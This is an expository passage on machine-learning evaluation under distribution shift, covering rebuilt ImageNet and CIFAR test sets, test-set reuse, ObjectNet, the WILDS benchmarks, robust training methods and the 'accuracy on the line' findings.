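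For example, suppose every image is either clear or murky, and workers tick clear images 90% of the time and murky ones 50% of the time. Of 1,000 original images, 900 are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them. Of 1,000 Flickr candidates, only 300 are clear. Suppose we then select the images from each set that exactly eight of ten workers ticked.

| Images with eight ticks out of ten | Clear | Murky | True selection frequency |
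|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 originals | 174 | 4 | 89% |
| From 1,000 candidates | 58 | 31 | 76% |

The matching procedure treats original and candidate images with eight ticks as equal. But more of the candidates are unclear images that got eight ticks by chance, because the candidate pool started with more unclear images. The matched set therefore comes out harder than the original, even though each measurement is right on average.

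Because the images were chosen for their ratings, averaging the same ratings again cannot reveal the bias, so Engstrom and colleagues collected new ones from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the copy. Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because they accepted only workers with good records. They also found the bias in the first study's data. When they chose images using five of the ten ratings and measured them with the other five, the average selection frequency fell from 71% to 69%.

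In a simplified version of their model, a share $n/(n+c)$ of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest is as poor as the unfiltered pool. Here $n$ is the number of workers per image and $c$ depends on the pool. With $c=4$, the share is 71% for ten workers per image and 91% for 40.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if the copy's true selection frequencies had matched the original's. Reweighting the images by the new ratings cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This corrected too little, because even 40 ratings leave some noise. Removing that noise gave a drop of 4.6 points with one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 with another. The corrected slope was 1.01 ± 0.09, so the larger gains on new images may not be real, but there is still no sign of diminishing returns.

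They could not say what causes the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select images more readily than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the model leaves out. The original images also had to be approved by two groups of workers several years apart, and the new ones only by the later group. The rest could be a real shift or some overfitting.

The correction shows that much of the drop came from a measurable difference in difficulty, not from an unexplained fragility to new images. It changes the practical meaning of the drop less, because the best network still misclassified 28% of the new photographs, and people had agreed that the labels were right. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where nobody matched images by selection frequency.

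### Why the order of models can survive

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the ranking stays the same. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$ and each model a skill $s$, and the model is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties in a test set have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy is

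$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Suppose $\sigma=1$ and two models have skills of 2 and 1.5. On a test set with mean difficulty 0, they score 92.1% and 85.6%. On a harder set with mean difficulty 0.5, they score 85.6% and 76.0%. The better model loses fewer points, so its lead grows from 6.5 points to 9.6. Harder images alone can thus produce a slope above 1, and this effect could hide a little overfitting.

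The formula also explains why a straight line through raw accuracies fails over a wide range. The ImageNet line predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. After converting accuracies with the inverse of $\Phi$, one line fits all the models, from 21% to 83%. Extending the raw line upwards gives about 80% on the copy for a model that scores 90% on the original, but that estimate is as doubtful as the one for Fisher vectors.

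Recht and colleagues do not claim that this explanation is correct. It assumes that the same images are hard for every model, in which case the ranking of models could never change. Different images may be hard for models that rely on different cues.

### How much harm does reusing a test set do?

Reusing a test set inevitably inflates the best scores somewhat. If 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, the best of them will score about one point too high on a test of 10,000 images and about eight points too high on a test of 100. Large test sets are therefore much harder to overfit by trial and error. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes the high risk of overfitting in the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks,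 and they acknowledged the risk.

Real models are also less varied than this calculation assumes. Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10, which makes it less likely that one will score best by luck. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes another possible protection, a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, so that small changes reveal little about the test labels. Researchers may follow a similar rule without intending to, because they mostly build on methods that clearly beat the previous best.

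The contest site Kaggle provides evidence on a larger scale. It shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data during a contest and uses another part, once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows contests in which the two scores diverged, but it includes those with the largest average differences, so it establishes that overfitting happens on Kaggle but not that it is common.

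MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, comes closest to having a set of spare original images. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs them from the government archive that supplied the originals. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) counts this among the replications that found no overfitting from test-set reuse.

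Miller and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), in which a program must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The usual score, F1, measures the overlap between the program's words and a person's answer. The researchers drew new passages from the original list of articles, paid workers to write questions under almost the same instructions, and reran more than 100 models from the leaderboard, including the language models BERT and XLNet. Scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average, much less than on the image benchmarks. One reason may be that workers wrote the questions themselves, so there was no pool of doubtful candidates to filter.

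They then repeated the procedure with other sources of text. The models' average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, although they had barely changed on a new test set from the original source. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

Newer language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions and their answers, a problem that ImageNet classifiers mostly avoided. Rebuilding the test can therefore check for memorisation as well as tuning. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models did about as well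 as on GSM8k.

### ObjectNet: changing the recipe on purpose

A test set rebuilt by the original method repeats the biases of the original. People who post photographs on Flickr usually show an object from a familiar angle in its usual surroundings, so both versions of ImageNet contain few overturned chairs. In 2019, Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues built a test set called ObjectNet to remove this regularity. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera.

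ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On these shared classes, models trained on ImageNet scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. This is several times the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet set, and it combines the effects of viewpoint, rotation, background and clutter.

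## Benchmarks of shifts that occur in practice: WILDS and its successors

The shifts in WILDS arise when people use a model at another hospital, with another camera or in a later year. ObjectNet's shifts were designed, for example by telling photographers to turn chairs over. WILDS shows that held-out scores can greatly overstate a model's performance under shifts that nobody designed.

### How WILDS was built

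Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and kept a dataset only if it met three conditions. Performance had to fall substantially under the shift, the split had to match a real use, and the training data had to come from several domains, so that a method could in principle learn what stays the same across them.

When the aim is to handle new domains, the training, validation and test sets share no domains. In iWildCam, where a model identifies animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras, the training images come from 243 cameras, the validation images from 32 others and the test images from another 48. Developers use the validation cameras to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so they can tune a model for a change of camera without using the test cameras. Most of the datasets also include held-out cases from the training domains, which serve as the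 ordinary held-out test.

### Camelyon17: tumour slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains 50 slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Pathologists had outlined the tumours by hand before Koh and colleagues turned the slides into a benchmark.

1. They cut each slide into patches 96 pixels square and labelled a patch "tumour" if its central 32-pixel square contained any tumour tissue.
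2. They discarded some of the patches to leave equal numbers of tumour and normal ones, so that guessing scores 50%.
3. They used 302,436 patches from three hospitals for training and held back another 33,560 from the same 30 slides.
4. They used the fourth hospital for validation and the fifth, whose slides looked the most distinctive, for the test.

They then trained the same network ten times from different random starting points. On average, it correctly classified 93.2% of the held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% of those from the fourth hospital and 70.3% of those from the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth hospital varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

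*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the same type of network but chose the final version by its score on the training hospitals alone, with a similar result. That version scored 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new hospitals.

Some of the fall may be due to how the held-back patches were chosen rather than to the change of hospital. They come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap, so a model may be tested on tissue it partly saw in training. Its accuracy on new slides from the three training hospitals could be lower than 93.2%, but WILDS has no such slides to test this.

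The fifth hospital's slides might also be harder for any model. To test this, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and scored the network on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Both models were scored on the same patches, so the 12-point gain comes from the change in training data, and training on more local slides would probably increase it. The estimate is rough because the standard error of the difference over ten runs is nearly four points.

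Most of the variation between these hospitals' slides comes from the dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue. Earlier research on a variant of the same data closed the gap by randomly altering the colours of the training images. That remedy depends on knowing what differs between hospitals.

### What each comparison measures

Koh and colleagues could not use the same comparison for all ten datasets. The table's last column gives the source of each comparison score. All figures come from standard training.

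| Dataset and shift | Measure | Comparison score | Score after shift | Source of the comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Same model, training hospitals |
| iWildCam, new cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Same model, training cameras |
| Py150, code from new projects | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | Same model, training projects |
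| CivilComments, demographic groups | Accuracy on worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | Same model, average over all comments |
| Amazon, new reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | Same model, average over reviews |
| OGB-MolPCBA, new molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | Model trained and tested on a random split |
| FMoW, later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | Model trained partly on later years |
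| RxRx1, new laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Model trained partly on the new batches |
| GlobalWheat, new countries | Detection accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | Model trained partly on the new countries |
| PovertyMap, new countries | Correlation with surveyed wealth | 0.60 | 0.45 | Model trained partly on the new countries |

The last four rows and the separate 12-point result for Camelyon17 measure the shortfall, which isolates the effect of the shift because both scores come from cases in the new setting. The first three rows measure the fall, which also includes any difference in difficulty between the settings.

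For iWildCam and Py150, the fall is probably close to the shortfall, because Koh and colleagues assigned cameras and code projects to the training and test sets at random. The iWildCam figure depends heavily on the measure. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a species that appears in only a few photographs counts as much as the empty frames that make up a third of the images. Macro F1 fell by 16 points, while ordinary accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. An ecologist counting endangered animals needs macro F1, but accuracy may matter more to someone who wants to discard empty frames. The results also depend on which cameras are drawn. On the validation cameras, macro F1 was 37.4, more than six points higher than on the test cameras, but accuracy was lower, at 62.7%.

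Both CivilComments figures come from the same test set, whose comments are from the same website as the training comments. The task is to flag toxic comments on news articles, and the model classifies 92.2% of the test comments correctly. Koh and colleagues then took the comments that mention each of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female", and split each set into toxic and non-toxic. On the worst of the resulting 16 groups, the model's accuracy is 56.0%. The overall score is correct, but this serious weakness is visible only when the results are broken down by group. Part of the difference may come from comments on which human raters also disagree, but the benchmark has too few comments in each group to train a separate model and check this.

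The Amazon dataset's performance gap is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy for a reviewer at a low percentile, and chance alone pushes the second figure down. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with Yelp reviews, which they left out of the benchmark. Their model predicted the correct star rating for 71.5% of reviews overall and 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Each reviewer had 25 test reviews, so if the model had been equally accurate for everyone, chance would still have put the 10th-percentile reviewer at 60.1%.

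### FMoW: a weakness that the held-out test did not show

In FMoW, a model classifies land use in satellite images, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on held-out images from the earlier period to 53.0% on the later ones, but the average hid almost all of the drop in one region.

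| Region | Before 2013 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

Africa had the second-highest accuracy in the earlier period and by far the lowest in the later one. A developer who had checked every region on the held-out test would have found no reason to worry about Africa. In CivilComments, by contrast, the breakdown by group shows in advance which groups are weak.

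A shortage of training images does not explain the result, since Oceania also had few and its accuracy held up. Koh and colleagues suggest that the land in Africa may have changed more over the period, and note that its mix of building types differs from that of other regions. When they replaced half of the training images with later ones, keeping the total the same, worst-region accuracy rose to 48.6%. Up-to-date training data therefore recovered about 16 of the 26 points that worst-region accuracy had lost between the two periods.

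### Real shifts that caused little or no drop

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets that they considered but left out. Several of these contain shifts that seem as serious as those in the datasets they kept.

- **Driving scenes.** A model trained on images from New York to detect the presence of cars, pedestrians and seven other kinds of object was right 87.9% of the time there and 86.9% in California. A model trained on a mix of day and night images scored 87.1% on a similar mix and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime.
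- **Later reviews.** A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on the later years instead gained at most 1.1 points in any year. For Yelp, the largest gain was about three points.
- **New reviewers.** On Yelp, average accuracy was 70.9% for reviewers in the training data and 71.5% for new ones.
- **New products.** A model trained on Amazon reviews of four product types scored 75.4% on those types and between 69% and 91% on others. Some of the differences were real shortfalls. On clothing it scored 75.2%, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. For most other product types, the shortfall was small or absent.

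The driving result depends on the task. Using the same images, other researchers found that models do worse at night when they must draw a box around each object or outline it. Koh and colleagues suggest that tail lights are enough to show that a car is present but help much less in marking its edges.

Another excluded dataset covers people whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict who was carrying one. When it was set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged were carrying one, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. The records seem to be less informative for some groups, possibly because of how the police decided whom to stop. Rarity in the training data is an unlikely explanation for the disparity, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up over 90% of the stops, and a model trained only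 on Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%.

Koh and colleagues excluded another dataset even though its performance drops were often large. The task is to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in a type of cell absent from training. For one protein, average precision fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0 on liver. A model trained on liver reached only 57.6, so nearly half of the fall came from harder data. Results also varied too much between cell types and between training runs to support a stable benchmark.

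The excluded cases show that a held-out score is not always misleading for a new city, year or set of users. They do not show how often it is misleading, because neither the included nor the excluded datasets are a random sample of the systems people use.

### Training methods meant to withstand shift

Koh and colleagues compared standard training with three methods that use the domain labels.

CORAL penalizes the network when the averages of its internal features, or the way those features vary together, differ across domains. On Camelyon17, this pushes the network towards features that have similar statistics at every training hospital.

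Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features whose best use differs between domains. If a pink stain suggested a tumour at one hospital and healthy tissue at another, the penalty would discourage the network from relying on colour.

Group DRO, a form of the distributionally robust training described earlier, minimises the error on the worst group. Write $R_g$ for a model's error on group $g$ and $\pi_g$ for that group's share of the training data. The two objectives are

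$$\text{standard: }\min_h \sum_g \pi_g R_g(h)\qquad\qquad \text{Group DRO: }\min_h \max_g R_g(h)$$

Suppose one model has an error rate of 5% on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 44% on the remaining group, and another model has an error rate of 10% on both. Standard training favors the first, whose average error is about 7%, and Group DRO favors the second.

| Dataset | Standard | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
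|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The methods generally did no better than standard training, and sometimes much worse, except on CivilComments. Even there, the simpler method of training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments did nearly as well. Toxic comments are a minority of the data, and this rebalancing raised accuracy on the worst group to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. The versions of CORAL and IRM tested on CivilComments already included this kind of rebalancing, which probably explains their gains. When Koh and colleagues tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties, the weakest setting they tried performed best on Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments.

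A model whose score falls less under shift can still do worse on the shifted data. On Py150, CORAL and IRM brought the scores on old and new code projects closer together, but both scored lower on new projects than standard training did.

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with DomainBed, a set of seven image benchmarks. In one, a model must recognise objects in photographs after training on cartoons, paintings and sketches. When every method received the same amount of tuning, none beat standard training by more than one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that models chosen by their scores on held-out data from the training domains did better in a new domain than models chosen by their scores on a separate domain. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that choosing by scores on a separate domain worked as well or better. They suggest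 that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since scores on a few very different domains do not reliably predict performance on another. In their 2024 survey, Yu and colleagues still knew of no method that had brought large gains across all kinds of shift.

Group DRO also requires developers to know which groups matter. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved that there is always some group such that, if developers leave it out of the objective, either standard training was already optimal for the remaining groups or Group DRO could return a model that does worse on the omitted group than standard training would. Their method needs no group labels. It finds the cases where a trained model gives the right answer low probability, and adjusts the model's output only along the directions in its internal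 features where those cases vary most. Without group labels, it improved accuracy for the worst group by 6.1 points on intensive-care records but by only 0.9 on a registry of heart patients.

### Adding unlabelled data

A hospital that buys a tumour detector usually has many slides that nobody has labelled. In 2021, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues added unlabelled data to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and tested methods that use it. Some align the features of labelled and unlabelled cases, and some train the model on its own confident predictions. Others first train the network on a task that needs no labels, such as recognising that two altered images are copies of the same original.

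Methods that use unlabelled data had limited success overall, but Camelyon17 was an exception. Standard training with varied image colours and positions scored 82.0% at the fifth hospital, and pre-training on unlabelled slides raised this to 91.4%. Two methods in which the model labels its own training cases scored only about 70%. Adding unlabelled data from the new setting can therefore make a model worse, and the developer needs some labelled cases from that setting to detect this.

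### Shifts over time and in tables of records

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) contains five datasets in which models train on data from earlier years and are tested on data from later ones. The tasks include predicting deaths in hospital, sorting news headlines by topic and identifying the sex of pupils in American school portraits. The portrait model trains on pictures taken before 1970 and is tested on later ones, in which hairstyles and clothes differ. Performance was on average 20% lower on later data than on held-out data from the training years, and none of the 13 training methods tested closed the gap.

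Yao and colleagues included only datasets that showed a substantial drop in performance, as WILDS did, so the 20% figure describes tasks already known to degrade over time. The Amazon reviews would not have qualified, because performance on them fell by about one point over time.

Many systems in use work on tables of records, such as loan applications or patient histories, which WILDS does not cover. In 2023, Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt published TableShift, a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, health and education. They tested 19 methods. Those designed to withstand shift could reduce the gap in accuracy between old and new settings, but they had lower accuracy in the old one, much as on Py150. Accuracy dropped more where the share of positive cases had changed more. Developers can often estimate this share before a system goes into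 use, so it is a useful early warning.

### What large pretrained models changed

The networks in the original WILDS experiments were small by current standards, and some were trained only on the benchmark's own data. Larger gains came from models already trained on huge image collections, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Researchers then fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on labelled data for one task.

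In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues reported 96.5% accuracy on Camelyon17's fifth hospital, higher than the original network scored at the hospitals it was trained on. They also raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 32.3% to about 50%. That year, Sachin Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on iWildCam.

| iWildCam, macro F1 | Original network | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras | 47.0 | 59.9 |
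| New cameras | 31.0 | 46.0 |
| Fall | 16.0 | 13.9 |

The new model does almost as well on unfamiliar cameras as the old one did on familiar ones. But its held-out score overstates its performance on unfamiliar cameras by nearly as much as the old model's did.

Fine-tuning is still necessary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a smaller CLIP model scored poorly on iWildCam and FMoW when given only the class names, and improved substantially with labelled examples. The poor initial scores also make it less likely that the model had memorised the answers from the web. Outsiders cannot check this directly because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images.

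High scores on Camelyon17 call for caution for a different reason, because its test set contains ten slides from one hospital and researchers have compared methods on it since the benchmark appeared. Koh and colleagues warned that developers could overfit their methods to these test sets, especially those with so few test domains. A score of 96.5% at the fifth hospital is good evidence that a model can handle that hospital's slides, but weaker evidence that it can handle a sixth hospital's, since the same network's score in the original experiments differed by almost 15 points between the fourth and fifth hospitals.

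## Comparing many models: how far the test score predicts the score after a shift

WILDS measures how much accuracy a given network loses when conditions change. Developers usually have several candidate models and want to know whether the one with the best test score will also do best in deployment. On the test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, it nearly always did. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues examined whether this holds for larger shifts and many more kinds of model.

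### Plotting one score against the other

The experiment has three steps.

1. Train many models on data from one setting, varying the type of model, its settings, the amount of data and the length of training.
2. Score each model on a held-out test set from that setting and on a test set from another.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its held-out accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy in the new setting on the vertical axis.

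If the points lie close to a rising line, held-out accuracy predicts accuracy in the new setting. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Miller and colleagues looked for it in more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks.

Both axes use the probit scale, the same $\Phi^{-1}$ conversion that let one line fit all the scores on the rebuilt ImageNet. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. Unlike raw accuracy, the probit scale has no upper or lower limit, and it stretches both ends, so the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 61%. Miller and colleagues found that lines fitted substantially better on this scale.

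### Shifts with a tight line

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | New test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same ten classes, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
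| CIFAR-10 | Test images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered household objects | Same objects, new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

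On CIFAR-10, training on as little as 1% of the data, stopping early or changing the settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as modern networks. Broad pretraining sometimes puts models above the line, as it did on iWildCam.

These values of $R^2$ cover models that range from poor to excellent, but a developer usually chooses among a few good ones. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like the one to the rebuilt CIFAR-10, the line predicts a model's new accuracy to within one percentage point. Two models whose predicted scores differ by less than two points could therefore rank in either order on the new data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) examines CIFAR-10 networks in a narrow range of test accuracy, from 88% to 95%. Conventional measures of performance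 on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted how useful the networks' internal features were for recognising other classes of object, which is a harder task than recognising the same classes in new photographs.

### Order, drop and remaining accuracy

A tight line means that the better model will probably stay better. It does not mean that the drop will be small, or that the accuracy left will be good enough for the job. Suppose four models meet one of two shifts, with invented numbers, and every model lies exactly on the line in both cases:

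$$\text{mild: } \Phi^{-1}(\text{new})=\Phi^{-1}(\text{old})-0.1 \qquad \text{severe: } \Phi^{-1}(\text{new})=0.6\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old})-0.3$$

| Held-out accuracy | After the mild shift | After the severe shift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.1% | 58.1% |
| 90% | 88.1% | 68.0% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 75.4% |
| 99% | 98.7% | 86.3% |

The correlation is perfect in both columns, and the models stay in the same order. But the best model's error rate rises from 1% to 1.3% under the mild shift and to 13.7% under the severe one. A user who needs 95% accuracy can use that model after the mild shift but none of the four after the severe one. The held-out scores are the same in both cases, so the user cannot tell from them which shift they face.

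On FMoW, the line relating test accuracy to accuracy after the shift has an $R^2$ of 0.984, but the original WILDS network classified only 32.3% of later images from Africa correctly. The size of a drop depends on the line's slope and offset, and estimating these requires labelled cases from the new setting.

In these experiments, the score after the shift is often much lower than the test score but can still be predicted from it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not imply this pattern, because it makes the new score predictable only when the two scores are nearly equal.

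### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on two clouds of points, one for each class. The clouds have centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary, and its accuracy depends on how far the centres lie from that boundary relative to the spread. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, and adds a push of size $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a classifier with weights $\theta$,

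$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every model. The second term differs between models, but it is tiny when the data have many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The simulation used 100,000 dimensions, where the overlap is typically about one part in 300. It also used $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, so a model with 95% test accuracy falls to 87.5% after the shift, and one with 80% falls to 72.2%.

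The explanation also indicates when models should not fall on a line. An adversary who knows the models can choose a change to the data that lowers some models' accuracy far more than others'. Noise can do the same if its shape differs from that of the data. For example, noise of equal strength in every direction swamps the directions in which the training data vary little and barely affects those in which they vary widely. A model that relies on the low-variation directions then loses more accuracy than an equally accurate model that does not.

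Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 when the noise was equal in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images. They present the theory only as a starting point, since it treats the data as two round clouds of points and photographs are not distributed that way.

Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra had proposed another explanation in 2020. In their account, the scores fall along a line when each case is about as likely in both settings and a model rarely gets a case right when a more accurate model gets it wrong. If the better model is right wherever the worse one is, no change in the mix of cases can make the worse model score higher.

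### Camelyon17 and inverse patterns

Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend between accuracy on held-out patches and accuracy at a new hospital for the tumour slides of Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out patches scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained large when they averaged each model over ten training runs and when they pretrained models on ImageNet. Strongly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. When they simulated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, repetition in the test set increased the spread much more than repetition in the training set did.

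Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift can also be negatively correlated on the same data. They took ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained from different starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data and with ten random seeds. Among classifiers built on the same network, higher held-out accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital in nearly every case.

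The held-out accuracies in that experiment varied little, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushes copies of a model to rely on different features. Their held-out accuracies varied more. Accuracy at the new hospital rose with held-out accuracy up to a point, then fell as held-out accuracy rose further. Part of this drop may be specific to this benchmark, because its training and held-out patches come from the same slides, and a model may raise its held-out score by learning features of those slides.

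The way researchers choose models can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the falling lines disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. An earlier study of many datasets found a similar band and reported no trade-off. Studies that keep only the models with the best held-out scores have the same problem, because they discard any model with lower held-out accuracy but higher accuracy on shifted data.

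Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five further datasets, using ordinary training methods. One was Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph is a misleading cue to the kind of bird. Models often reached their best held-out score and their best score after the shift at different stages of training. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. They suggest informally that a rising line goes with small shifts, that scattered or falling patterns become more likely as more of the cues in the training data become misleading, and that no model does well under an extreme shift.

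*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) studies a different task, recognising combinations of attributes that never occurred together in training, such as a red ball after training on red cubes and blue balls. It reports a trade-off in most cases between performance on familiar and new combinations. The models that did best on new combinations had usually fitted the familiar ones poorly. The paper still selects models by held-out accuracy on familiar combinations, to avoid choosing these underfitted models.

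### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions under which models with higher test accuracy can have lower accuracy after a shift. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, gave some training digits the wrong label, and trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The new test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one, but when many were wrong, they did worse.

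They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which geographic region partly predicted the label.

| Training labels | Networks fit every training label? | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rising |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Yes | Falling |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | No | Rising, but weaker |

This happens because a model can fit a wrong label only by using features that have nothing to do with the task. The weight it gives them does little harm in the original setting, but a shift that moves many of these features against the model's answer can reverse that answer. Suppose a model gives a case a score of +10, where any positive score means "ill", and the shift lowers the score by 0.5 on average for each irrelevant feature the model uses. With 10 such features the score falls to 5 and the answer stays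 the same, but with 30 it falls to −5 and the answer changes. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of such an error that approaches 1 as the number of irrelevant features grows.

In their simulations, held-out accuracy rose with the size of the dataset, but when some labels were wrong, accuracy after the shift fell, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. Corruption with probability 0.5 is extreme, and the researchers created the link between region and label themselves. The result shows how higher held-out accuracy can come with lower accuracy after a shift, but it does not show that ordinary datasets often contain enough errors for this to happen. Stopping training before the model has memorised every label is a simple precaution.

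### What a clean line leaves untested

Many researchers took the lines as evidence that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the lines show that the benchmarks do not test for shortcuts. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a benchmark can test for shortcuts only if the link between the shortcut and the label reverses, or weakens enough, in the new setting.

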